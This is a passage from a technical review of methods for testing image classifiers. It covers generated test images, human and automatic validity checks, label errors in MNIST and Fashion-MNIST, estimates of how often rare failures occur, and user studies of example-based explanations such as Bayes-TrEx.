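Sinvad's generated house numbers were often valid but rarely still showed the intended digit, "5". The two assessors agreed about 74 of the 100 images and found 67 of those valid, which is the 90% in the table. Only about six of the valid images (9%) still showed a "5", and one of the others had become a "1". A tester who counted every changed answer as a mistake would have reported 100 mistakes.

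Some of this loss may come from the photographs. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, which can hardly turn a "5" into another digit, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. The photographs are 32 pixels wide and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some that hadn't changed. Asking people to label the unaltered photographs would show how often that happens. Misreading can't explain most of Sinvad's result, though, which is much worse than DLFuzz's on the same task.

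The ImageNet figure for Sinvad is much less certain. The assessors agreed on only 10 of its 20 images and accepted six of those, so the 60% acceptance rate has a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

### Why automatic validators miss this

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so software testers have built automatic validators. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training images and reject any image that the VAE reconstructs too inaccurately. SelfOracle sets its error threshold so that it should reject only 0.01% of ordinary images. DAIV chooses the threshold that best separates ordinary images from an unrelated set, such as clothing for the digit task or celebrity faces for ImageNet.

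Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers and ImageNet images. Across the three tasks, people rejected 26 images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, the two tools that use a learned generator, but both validators accepted all 26.

ImageNet contains so many different edges, colours and textures that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost any arrangement of them. Some of Sinvad's pictures were incoherent patchworks of these features. People didn't recognise anything in them, but the VAE reconstructed them well. It also reconstructed many of the celebrity faces well, so no threshold worked well for DAIV. A generator trained on the same images as the validator will tend to reproduce the same small features, even when the whole picture makes no sense. Samples from Bayes-TrEx also come from learned generators, so a validator of this kind would probably filter them poorly.

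The validator also cannot detect lost labels. It never receives the intended class, so it cannot flag a clean "1" that was supposed to be a "5".

The validators also reject images that people recognise easily. DeepXplore often lightened the black background of the handwritten digits, and SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 digits that people considered valid. DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training set, and both validators rejected all 46 that people accepted.

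Averaged over tools and tasks, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

The later benchmark by Maryam and colleagues uses the same search for all three kinds of generator, so differences in the results don't come from the search algorithm. They tried to make 100 starting images for each generator and task, and kept those that the classifier labelled as expected. The search then had up to 250 rounds to change the classifier's label for each image. 364 people judged the images, with two people judging each one.

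These are the counts for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the larger of two step sizes:

| Dataset | Generator | Usable starting images | Answers changed | Valid | Intended class kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |

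With the VAE on MNIST, the search changed the classifier's answer for all 99 starting images. Both assessors accepted 73 of the resulting images as digits, but only 36 of those still showed the intended digit, so 36% of the apparent mistakes were confirmed. With the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, the search changed the answer for all 87 starting images. Of the resulting images, 54 were valid and 37 of those kept their class, so 43% of the apparent mistakes were confirmed. Most of the valid MNIST images no longer clearly showed the intended digit, while most of the unconfirmed CIFAR-10 images weren't clearly valid.

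Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion models kept up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10. Their counts are 37 and 5, so the ratio is about seven, and 32 is the difference.

The validity percentages can't be compared directly with those of the earlier study, because here an image on which the assessors disagreed still counts in the total, which lowers the percentage. Sinvad's 90% on house numbers would be 67% if counted this way.

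Counting changed answers can also rank the generators wrongly. On house numbers with large steps, the diffusion model changed the most answers (95), followed by the GAN (83) and the VAE (66), but only 4 of the diffusion model's images kept their class, compared with 15 of the GAN's and 8 of the VAE's. With small steps, the diffusion model changed 66 answers, and 15 of the images kept their class. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all their tests that larger steps do harm, but here the larger steps produced more apparent mistakes and far fewer real ones.

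Naming the intended class in the prompt doesn't guarantee an image of that class either. The diffusion model received a description of the class throughout the search. For pizza with large steps, 63 of 73 valid images were still pizza, but for teddy bears, only 46 of 82 valid images were still teddy bears.

### Which images people are shown

*DILLEMA* (2025) uses diffusion and language models to alter existing photographs. In a human check on ImageNet, 299 of 300 altered images kept their class. This result is not directly comparable with those of the two larger studies, because the 300 were a random sample of everything the method produced, while the larger studies examined only apparent mistakes, the images that changed the classifier's answer. An accurate classifier usually changes its answer when the object has changed, so images that lost their class are much more common among apparent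 mistakes than among altered images in general. A sample of 300 apparent mistakes would allow a fairer comparison.

The study of HyNeA by Weissl and colleagues did examine apparent mistakes, and it measured realism and class separately. People rated each image's realism from 1 to 5 and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether it contained the original object. HyNeA scored 79% for keeping the object, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, a diffusion-based search, and 29% for Mimicry. Their realism scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were 0.75, 0.44 and 0.39 respectively. HyNeA's advantage is plausible because its images also stayed closer to their originals. However, the figures are rough because only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was modest, and GIFTbench covered just two of the ten classes, so people judged only four of its images.

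### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can apply a written definition of validity to an image, which a VAE can't. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic validators with the human judgements from Riccio and Tonella's study, to which they added 400 ImageNet images. Three of the validators were the vision-language models GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and LLaVA. Their own validator, also called DeepNaqqal, is an image network that they fine-tuned on human judgements.

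The last row of the table is calculated from the counts in the original study, which had too few ImageNet images to give a useful figure for the larger set.

| Agreement with people | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 68% | 90% |
| LLaVA | 67% | 61% | 87% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | |

GPT-5.1 did worse on both digit tasks than a rule that accepts every input. It rejected 73 of the 99 slightly noisy digits from DLFuzz, all of which people had considered valid. Current models may do better, since GPT-5.1 is about a year old, but they would need the same comparison with human judgments before anyone relied on them.

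DeepNaqqal beat the simple rule by only two points on MNIST and five on house numbers. To test it on an unfamiliar tool, Maryam and colleagues also trained it without any of Sinvad's images and then tested it on them. Its agreement with people was 83% on house numbers, where accepting everything gives 90.5%. On ImageNet it was 77.3%, the same as for DAIV and LLaVA, probably because all three accepted every image. Anyone filtering Bayes-TrEx samples this way should therefore collect human judgements on images from the same generator. A rule that accepts everything can have high overall agreement while catching no invalid images, so the share of invalid images caught would be a more useful measure.

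All of this concerns only validity. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) also checks the right answer, using a vision-language model as a judge. It tests other vision-language models by altering the picture, the question or both. The judge first receives the original input with its correct answer and decides whether the altered version should have the same answer. It receives the tested model's output only after that decision, and then decides whether the output is wrong.

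Of 148,314 apparent mistakes, the judge confirmed 81.7%. In another 14.8% the right answer had changed, and most of the rest were invalid inputs or acceptable answers in different words. Nine graduate students labelled a sample without knowing the judge's decisions. They agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed mistakes, depending on the task and the kind of failure.

The experiment also shows that selecting apparent mistakes raises the share of pictures whose right answer has changed. Before testing, a filter removed altered pictures that looked too different from the original. The right answer had changed in 4.6% of a random sample of those that passed. Among the altered pictures that changed a model's output, the judge rejected between 8.4% and 13.7%, including a few for other reasons.

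This judge's task was easier than GPT-5.1's in the validity test, because it could compare each altered input with an original whose correct answer was known. A sample from a posterior has no original, so neither this comparison nor the method in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) can be applied to it. That method reduces the human work by training a validator on measures of the difference between an image and its source.

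An object detector can check a generated image using only the name of the intended object, without an original to compare it with. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, seven people looked at 699 generated images and said whether each showed the intended object, the classifier's answer, both or neither. The detector agreed with them on whether the intended object was present in 521 cases. It rejected 99 images in which people saw the object and passed 79 in which they didn't. Those 79 errors are more serious for a tester, because the classifier may be right not to name an object that isn't there.

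Automatic judgements of realism can also be wrong. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), language models that accept images rate pictures much as people do overall, but struggle with checks that people find easy, such as whether a body has the correct anatomy. It may be safer to let a model suggest labels for people to check. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tried this on difficult images in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, and annotators confirmed a model's suggestion or used it in their own label about half the time.

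### Labels for posterior samples

Bayes-TrEx uses posterior sampling and needs no starting image, so its samples have no intended class that generation could change. But they also have no label to compare with the classifier's prediction.

Testers most often respond by limiting the latent vectors, which mainly helps with validity. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly on house numbers and ImageNet because it had no such limits, whereas Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. On handwritten digits, however, both tools failed to preserve over 40% of the labels. Maryam and colleagues also lost many labels, although they restricted every latent number to the range observed for their generator. Such limits keep the search among images that the generator normally makes, but a generator trained on all ten digits normally makes both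 "5"s and "6"s, so the search can still turn a "5" into a "6".

Restricting each number separately also sets a fairly loose limit. With 100 standard Gaussian numbers, a typical latent vector has a length of about 10. A vector in which every number is 3 has a length of 30, although each number is within the range one would see in a thousand draws. The prior in Bayes-TrEx depends on the whole vector and would make this one extremely improbable. Posterior sampling therefore already includes a stricter limit, as does truncation to some extent, but neither provides a label.

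Removing the "8"s from the generator does provide a right answer, but only a negative one: the image is not an "8". People can check this by answering "Is this an 8?" for each image, which is quicker than choosing among ten digits. If they find no "8" in 100 independent samples, the true share of "8"s is probably below 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A hundred samples from a single chain would support a weaker conclusion. People also need to say whether they see a digit at all, because a smudge isn't an "8" but has no correct label either.

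A known scene description that includes each object's class, such as a CLEVR scene graph, gives the complete answer. Moving a cube or changing its colour leaves it listed as a cube. DeepJanus instead describes a digit by the curves of its strokes, and bending them can turn a "5" into something else. With this method, 93% of the valid handwriting images kept their label, but only 9% of the valid house-number images did. Even with CLEVR, the tester should check that every listed object is visible, since one object can hide another.

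Samples from a learned generator with all its classes still need human labels, and two per image are often too few. Suppose that 70% of people would read an image as a "5" and 30% as a "6". Two people will both answer "5" 49% of the time, both answer "6" 9% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time. A study that keeps only unanimous answers would usually either record this image as a plain "5" or discard it. Ten people would all answer "5" less than 3% of the time, so the disagreement would almost always show. Having more labels matters most for samples with tied confidences, because the investigator wants to measure that disagreement.

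The wording of the question also matters. Merabishvili and colleagues sorted their images by original class and asked, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" Someone who has just been told that a shape is a "5" may see a "5" in it. Riccio and Tonella had people choose among ten digits and "not a digit", which avoids suggesting an answer and records which digit people saw if it wasn't the expected one. This format also suits posterior samples better, since they have no class to ask about.

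## From found examples to claims about the classifier

If people agree that a picture shows a "5" and the classifier confidently calls it a "3", the classifier makes that mistake at least once. Developers usually want to claim more, for example that the mistake is common or systematic, or that they now understand the classifier. Found examples can't support those claims without further evidence, such as a count over random images or a test on new ones.

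### Ties and mistakes in the test sets

A test set is sometimes enough to show that a behaviour exists. Booth and colleagues searched their test set for ties, where two classes each had a confidence between 40% and 60%. They also searched for confident mistakes, where the classifier had at least 85% confidence in a class other than the label.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
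| Images in the test set | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Ties in the test set | 12 | 162 | not reported |
| Pairs of classes with such a tie | 10 | 12 | not reported |
| Pairs for which the sampler found a tie | 38 | 28 | none |
| Confident mistakes, going by the labels | 84 | 802 | 28 |

The sampler found ties for at least 28 pairs of digits that have none in the test set. The number of examples per pair means little, because the sampler keeps producing them for as long as it runs. The 12 ties in the test set are real handwriting, while the sampled ties came from a VAE that blurs its digits, so the sampled ties are weaker evidence that the classifier will meet such images in practice.

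The 28 CLEVR mistakes cover four targets. The classifier wrongly detected one cylinder in 15 test scenes, one cube in eight and one sphere in five. It never wrongly detected two cylinders in the test scenes, though the sampler did find scenes where this happens. The two results are compatible because the mistake could be too rare to appear in the test set. If a scene has five objects and each is equally likely to be a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, about 2,000 of the 15,000 test scenes contain no cylinder. If something never occurs in *N* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*N*, so the mistake could still occur in up to 0.15% of scenes without cylinders.

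### How many MNIST labels are wrong

Booth and colleagues looked at all 84 MNIST mistakes and judged the label wrong in 60, which leaves 24 genuine mistakes by the classifier. A published audit of the same test set found far fewer wrong labels.

For that audit, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained a small network and used it to flag the 100 test images with the least plausible labels. Five online workers then said whether they saw the labelled digit, the digit the network predicted, both or neither in each image. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers saw the labelled digit. This happened for 15 images, or 0.15% of the test set.

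A formula from Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, makes it possible to compare the two counts:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole test set, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that count as classifier mistakes, *f* is the share of all images that count as mistakes, and θ is the share of apparent mistakes whose labels are wrong. For MNIST, *f* is 0.84%. If π is 0.15%, the audited figure, then θ is at most 18%, or 15 of the 84 apparent mistakes, even if the classifier contradicts every wrong label. Booth and colleagues can be right about 60 images only if at least 0.6% of the test labels are wrong, four times the audited figure.

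Wrong labels are more common among a classifier's apparent mistakes. In Guo's study of ImageNet, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 28% among the apparent mistakes of one ResNet-50 classifier and 61% among those shared by all 66 classifiers. But MNIST has a much lower overall rate of wrong labels. The audit may have missed some errors, since the workers saw only flagged images. However, another network is likely to flag an image that one network confidently gets wrong, so the workers probably saw many of the 84 images and accepted their labels.

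The discrepancy may arise because the table groups images by the classifier's answer instead of by their label. Booth and colleagues write that all eight mistakes among the images labelled "2" clearly show other digits, five of them "7"s. In the audit, however, the workers agreed on a digit other than the label for only ten images in the entire test set. If the table does group images by the classifier's answer, the five would be correctly labelled "7"s that the classifier took for "2"s, and most of the 60 would be genuine classifier mistakes. Any wrong labels would have to be among the other 24, a number much closer to the audit's 15. Looking up the labels of those eight images would settle this.

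For Fashion-MNIST, Booth and colleagues relabelled ten mistakes per class, except for trousers, which had only three. They report 42 wrong labels out of 93 in the text but 52 in a table caption. Another table lists 51 genuine mistakes, which leaves 42 wrong labels. Either figure is plausible for clothing. In *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, Müller and Markert (2019) reviewed the 180 training images whose labels had the lowest probability under a network. They judged 64 of the labels to be wrong, although they kept the label when in doubt. Many of the disputed images could be a shirt, a dress or a top, and people may not agree on those at 28 by 28 pixels. The share of wrong labels among all 802 mistakes could also differ from the share in the sample, because the sample gives every class except trousers equal weight.

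The appendix describes the 84 and the 802 as total misclassifications, so some of them may have had confidence below 85%. All 28 CLEVR mistakes are genuine because the labels come from the scene graphs.

### Full galleries of rare behaviours

An investigator can collect 2,000 samples of a behaviour that occurs in one of every 50 images from the generator, and 2,000 of another that occurs in one of every million. The two sets of samples are the same size, although the first behaviour is 20,000 times more common.

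The missing number is the denominator of Bayes' rule, which MCMC never calculates. If *L* is the likelihood, scaled so that a perfect match gets 1, the denominator is

$$Z = \int p(z)\, L(g(z))\, dz$$

*Z* is roughly the share of the generator's images that show the behaviour.

The sampler's success at finding ties can be a misleading guide to how common they are. Ties are more than 13 times as common in the clothing test set as in the digit test set, yet the sampler found them for fewer pairs of clothing classes than pairs of digits.

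RoCUS, Zhou and colleagues' method for robots, avoids part of the problem by setting the relaxation width so that it covers a chosen fraction of ordinary cases. Booth and colleagues used the same width for every target, so the fraction differs from one gallery to the next, and they don't report it.

### Estimating the rate

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw images from the generator at random and count the matches. With *k* matches, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so 100 matches put it at 10%. Collecting 100 matches takes about 5,000 images for the behaviour that occurs once in 50 images, and about 100 million for the one that occurs once in a million. A graphics card could probably generate 100 million small digit images within a day or so, but the same number of CLEVR scenes, at 3.75 seconds each, would take it about 12 years.

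Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing latent vectors from a different distribution, $q(z)$, that produces the behaviour more often. Each match then counts for less, in proportion to how much *q* favours it:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\, L(g(z_i))$$

Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever a single latent number exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million under the prior, a standard bell curve. If we draw from a bell curve centred on 4.75 instead, half the draws match. A match at exactly 4.75 gets a weight of about 0.000013, and matches further out get smaller weights. A thousand of these draws then give the rate with a standard error of about 7% of its value. Reaching the same precision with draws from the prior would take nearly 200 million of them.

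The investigator can choose *q* by fitting a distribution to MCMC samples, but the estimate will then omit any region the chains missed. If the behaviour also occurs below −4.75, the true rate is two in a million. A thousand draws centred on 4.75 will never land there, so the estimate will be half the true rate and the standard error will still look small. With thousands of latent numbers, a few draws can also get nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable.

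Multilevel splitting reaches a rare behaviour through a series of less rare ones. To find out how often a generator without "8"s produces images that the classifier confidently calls "8", the investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 latent vectors from the prior and record the classifier's confidence in "8" for each image.
2. Set a low threshold, note what share of the images exceed it, and discard the rest.
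3. Copy the remaining vectors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by 20 MCMC steps that follow the prior, rejecting any step that takes the confidence below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat from step 2 until it reaches the desired confidence.

The rate is the product of the shares. The following numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the product shrinks.

| Threshold for confidence in "8" | Share above it | Product so far |
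|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 in 125 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 1 in 1 million |

This splitting run takes 81,000 images and gives a standard error of about 30% at best, since copies of the same vector start out identical. Counting mistakes among random images would take about 11 million images for the same precision. With CLEVR, splitting would take three and a half days and counting would take 16 months. Splitting can still miss a kind of mistake if the images that lead to it score too low to pass an early threshold.

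All these methods estimate how often the behaviour occurs among the generator's images. An investigator can also measure the rate of ties directly on real images, such as a million scans of handwriting, without labelling them, because a tie depends only on the classifier's output. Counting mistakes would require labels for at least the confident predictions.

### When the search finds nothing

A search for a behaviour can find no examples because the behaviour is very rare or absent, because the generator can't produce the images that would show it, or because the chain got stuck. Several of Booth and colleagues' searches found none, including those for "0" and "7" among the digits and for 17 pairs of clothing classes.

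Ties in the test set, which occur for twelve pairs of clothing classes, can help distinguish these explanations. If one of those pairs is among the 17 that the sampler missed, the classifier can be split between the two classes, so the cause is either the generator or the chain. The investigator can then look for a latent vector that reproduces the real image. If the generated copy also splits the classifier, the generator can make such images and the chain failed to reach them. If no latent vector gives a good copy, the generator is the more likely cause. Booth and colleagues show both sets of ties but don't make this comparison.

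When there is no real example to start from, random images still give an upper limit on the rate. Zhou and colleagues looked for confusing movements by a robot arm, in which the hand moves towards the wrong side before reaching its target. They found none in 2,000 targets for an arm trained by trial and error. If the targets were independent random draws, the rate is probably below 0.15%. This limit is more informative than "none found", and it doesn't depend on whether a chain has converged.

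### Estimating coverage

A successful search can also leave part of the level set unexplored. Booth and colleagues leave estimating this coverage to future work. The Good–Turing estimate would be a reasonable start. People first sort independent samples into kinds, such as "thin '8's" or "'6's with a short stem". If $n_1$ kinds appear exactly once among *n* samples, the chance that the next sample belongs to a new kind is about $n_1/n$. With 300 samples and nine kinds that appear once, about 3% of the posterior belongs to unseen kinds.

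The estimated chance of finding a new kind of example depends on how finely people divide the kinds, and the estimate fails if the samples come from a stuck chain. Such a chain might return 300 thin "8"s and nothing else. No kind would then appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. Drawing samples from many separate chains makes this less likely.

Keeping only the most extreme cases also reduces coverage. Zhou and colleagues ran a robot through *N* random layouts of obstacles and kept the *k* layouts on which its path was straightest. With a small *N*, the selected layouts didn't show clearly that straight paths need an open diagonal corridor. With a large *N*, they showed this clearly but no longer showed a second pattern, in which obstacles at the two ends of the corridor helped to keep the path straight. Posterior sampling showed both patterns, because it favours the closest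 matches without discarding everything below a fixed cut-off.

### From a group of examples to a systematic failure

A failure is systematic if it recurs across inputs that share a describable feature. Booth and colleagues noticed, for example, that their clothing classifier often mistook chunky shoes for bags. To turn such an observation into a claim, the investigator has to group the examples, state what they have in common, and test the idea on new images.

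People can group the examples by eye or use an algorithm that clusters the latent vectors. Either way, a tight cluster may only reflect where an MCMC chain spent its time. A cluster of latent vectors also may not correspond to anything people can describe.

Once there is a candidate feature, the investigator needs to know how common it is among ordinary images. A feature that appears in most of the failures may appear in most of the other images as well. Bayes' rule gives the failure rate for images with the feature:

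$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{feature}) = P(\text{failure}) \times \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{feature})}$$

Suppose that 60% of the false "bags" are shoes with thick soles, and that such shoes make up 5% of the generator's non-bag images. Thick-soled shoes are then 12 times as likely as the average non-bag image to be mistaken for a bag. If the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, theirs is 12 in 10,000, so the classifier still avoids this mistake on 99.88% of them. A failure can therefore be both systematic and rare. The samples provide only the 60%, so the 5% and the overall failure rate have to come from random images.

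The test must use images that the investigator chose without looking at the classifier's answers. The examples that suggested the idea can't also confirm it, because almost any group of images has something in common. Someone who checks 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level should expect one of them to appear significant. If the numbers in the example are right, the classifier should mislabel as bags about 30 of 25,000 new thick-soled shoes and about one of 25,000 other garments.

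### A robot arm that reached only to the left

Zhou and colleagues went through most of these steps with a seven-jointed robot arm mounted at the edge of a table. The arm has to reach a random point under a T-shaped divider, on the left or right side. One of their controllers pulls the hand towards the target and deflects it around obstacles. This method is guaranteed to work for a moving point. In simulation, the hand reached every target on its own, but succeeded less than 15% of the time with the rest of the arm attached.

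To find out why, Zhou and colleagues sampled the targets that the hand came closest to reaching. All of them were on the left. They explain that the controller ignores the forearm and elbow, which can get stuck on the edge of the divider. This happens more easily on the right because the arm isn't symmetrical. They increased the clearance around the edge from 10 to 20 centimetres, which keeps the hand and the rest of the arm further away. When they sampled again, the successful targets were on both sides.

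This is good evidence that the change removed the asymmetry, but it doesn't show how much more often the arm succeeds. The sampled successes would be just as symmetrical if the arm reached 5% of the targets on each side. Zhou and colleagues write that the success rate improved drastically but give no figure. Running both versions on a few hundred random targets per side would provide one.

The original samples also give too favourable a picture of the left side, because they include only successes. Targets were equally likely on either side, so if all the successes were on the left, the arm reached less than 30% of the targets there.

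Zhou and colleagues found another asymmetry in the robot that crosses an area full of obstacles. When they sampled layouts that led to nearly straight paths, a neural network trained to imitate example routes mostly passed the obstacles on the left. Two other controllers had no such preference. Many independent restarts of the sampler gave the same result, so a stuck chain is an unlikely explanation. The network's structure is the same for left and right, so they conclude that the preference comes from the examples or from chance during training. Retraining on mirrored examples, and on the same examples with a different random start, would help separate the two. For each controller, they also compared the obstacle positions in the samples with those in random layouts, as Bayes' rule requires.

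### Whether examples help people predict a model

Booth and colleagues consider a model transparent when a user can develop a correct understanding and expectation of its behaviour. They don't report a user study, so nobody knows whether Bayes-TrEx achieves this. Researchers usually test this kind of understanding by asking people to predict the model's answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a bird classifier, counts a prediction as successful if it matches the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Someone who recognises every bird could therefore do badly if they didn't anticipate the classifier's mistakes.

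*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares real and synthetic examples. It studies feature maps, which are groups of units inside an image classifier that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Participants saw images that produced very strong and very weak responses in a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would also produce a strong response. They received feedback after every choice.

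| Examples shown | Correct choices, first experiment (10 people) | Correct choices, second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92% | 91% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and people in the first experiment did little better without any examples. The second column shows accuracy with nine strong and nine weak examples. With a single strong example, accuracy fell to 73% for real photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than other people.

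The advantage of real photographs doesn't necessarily extend to Bayes-TrEx. The synthetic images came from maximising a feature map's response and often look abstract, whereas a generator is meant to make ordinary-looking pictures. The task was also easy by design, since the two photographs came from opposite extremes, and Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that people might do worse on less extreme ones. But showing weak responses alongside strong ones helped, which suggests an easy improvement to Bayes-TrEx. A gallery of shoes that the classifier takes for bags may be more useful next to similar shoes that it classifies correctly.

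### Choosing examples by Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching also uses Bayes' rule to choose examples, but for a different purpose. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, start from an image and the classifier's answer, and look for training images that would lead a learner to predict that answer. A second neural network stands in for the learner. The probability of choosing a set of examples *E* for an image *d* with the answer *y* is

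$$P(E \mid y, d) \;\propto\; f_L(y \mid d, E)$$

where $f_L$ is the probability that the simulated learner gives to *y* after seeing *E*. Bayes-TrEx has no counterpart to $f_L$. It selects images by the classifier's output and the prior, without considering what a viewer will learn from them.

In the experiment, 631 participants each saw about 150 images and had to say which of two categories the classifier had chosen for each one. Some saw only the image, while others also saw four example images, saliency maps or both. Nobody received feedback. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images, far more often than in normal use. The table compares participants who got no explanation with those who got both saliency maps and examples chosen to be helpful.

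| Share of correct predictions | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them. The explanation made them better at predicting its mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers, so the overall gain depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the two effects stayed the same for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, people's overall accuracy at predicting its answers would fall from about 80% without an explanation to 75% with one. The explanation would help overall only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 36% of images.

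The improvement in anticipating mistakes came mainly from the saliency maps. Across all conditions, having examples made no significant difference, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Well-chosen examples did better than randomly chosen ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly so when it was wrong.

The examples in this study were ordinary training images of the two categories and didn't show the classifier making mistakes, so the study doesn't test Bayes-TrEx. A gallery of confident mistakes might teach people more about when the classifier fails. It could also make them expect failure far too often, since the gallery doesn't show how rare the mistakes are. Telling viewers the estimated rate of mistakes might prevent this, and an experiment could compare galleries with and without it.

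More recent studies use a design that would suit such an experiment, though with other kinds of explanation. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants see five images with the classifier's answer and an explanation, then predict its answers for seven new images. An extra easy question identifies people who aren't paying attention. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predict how an AI will classify graphs of measurements over time. They learn the AI's answer after each prediction during training but not during the test. The explanations are heatmaps whose accuracy varies between groups, from an exact match with the right part of the graph to an overlap of only 55%.

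A test of Bayes-TrEx could have one group study samples from the posterior, another study the same number of test-set images, and a third see no examples. All three would then predict the classifier's answers on new, real images. The test should report results for correct and incorrect answers separately, because the experiment on Bayesian teaching shows that an average can hide opposite effects. Asking people how sure they are would also help, since examples could increase their confidence without improving their predictions.

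### Too much trust after an empty search

Booth and colleagues warn that finding no bad examples doesn't mean a system has no defects, and that designers and users might come to trust it too much. The experiment on Bayesian teaching makes this concern more plausible, because people already tended to assume that the classifier would be right, and a search that found no bad examples would seem to confirm it.

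A related risk arises when a search succeeds and people explain the examples with saliency maps or similar methods, because an explanation may increase trust in the classifier even if it is uninformative. Booth and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people complied more readily with a request when it came with a meaningless reason than when it came with none. They want researchers to test whether explanations help people moderate their trust and overrule the model when they should.

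Readers may take "We found no confident mistakes" to mean that there are none. A more careful report would reduce this risk by giving the number of independent images, the generator they came from, and the highest rate of such mistakes still consistent with finding none. It would also state whether the same search had found a known mistake planted as a check.
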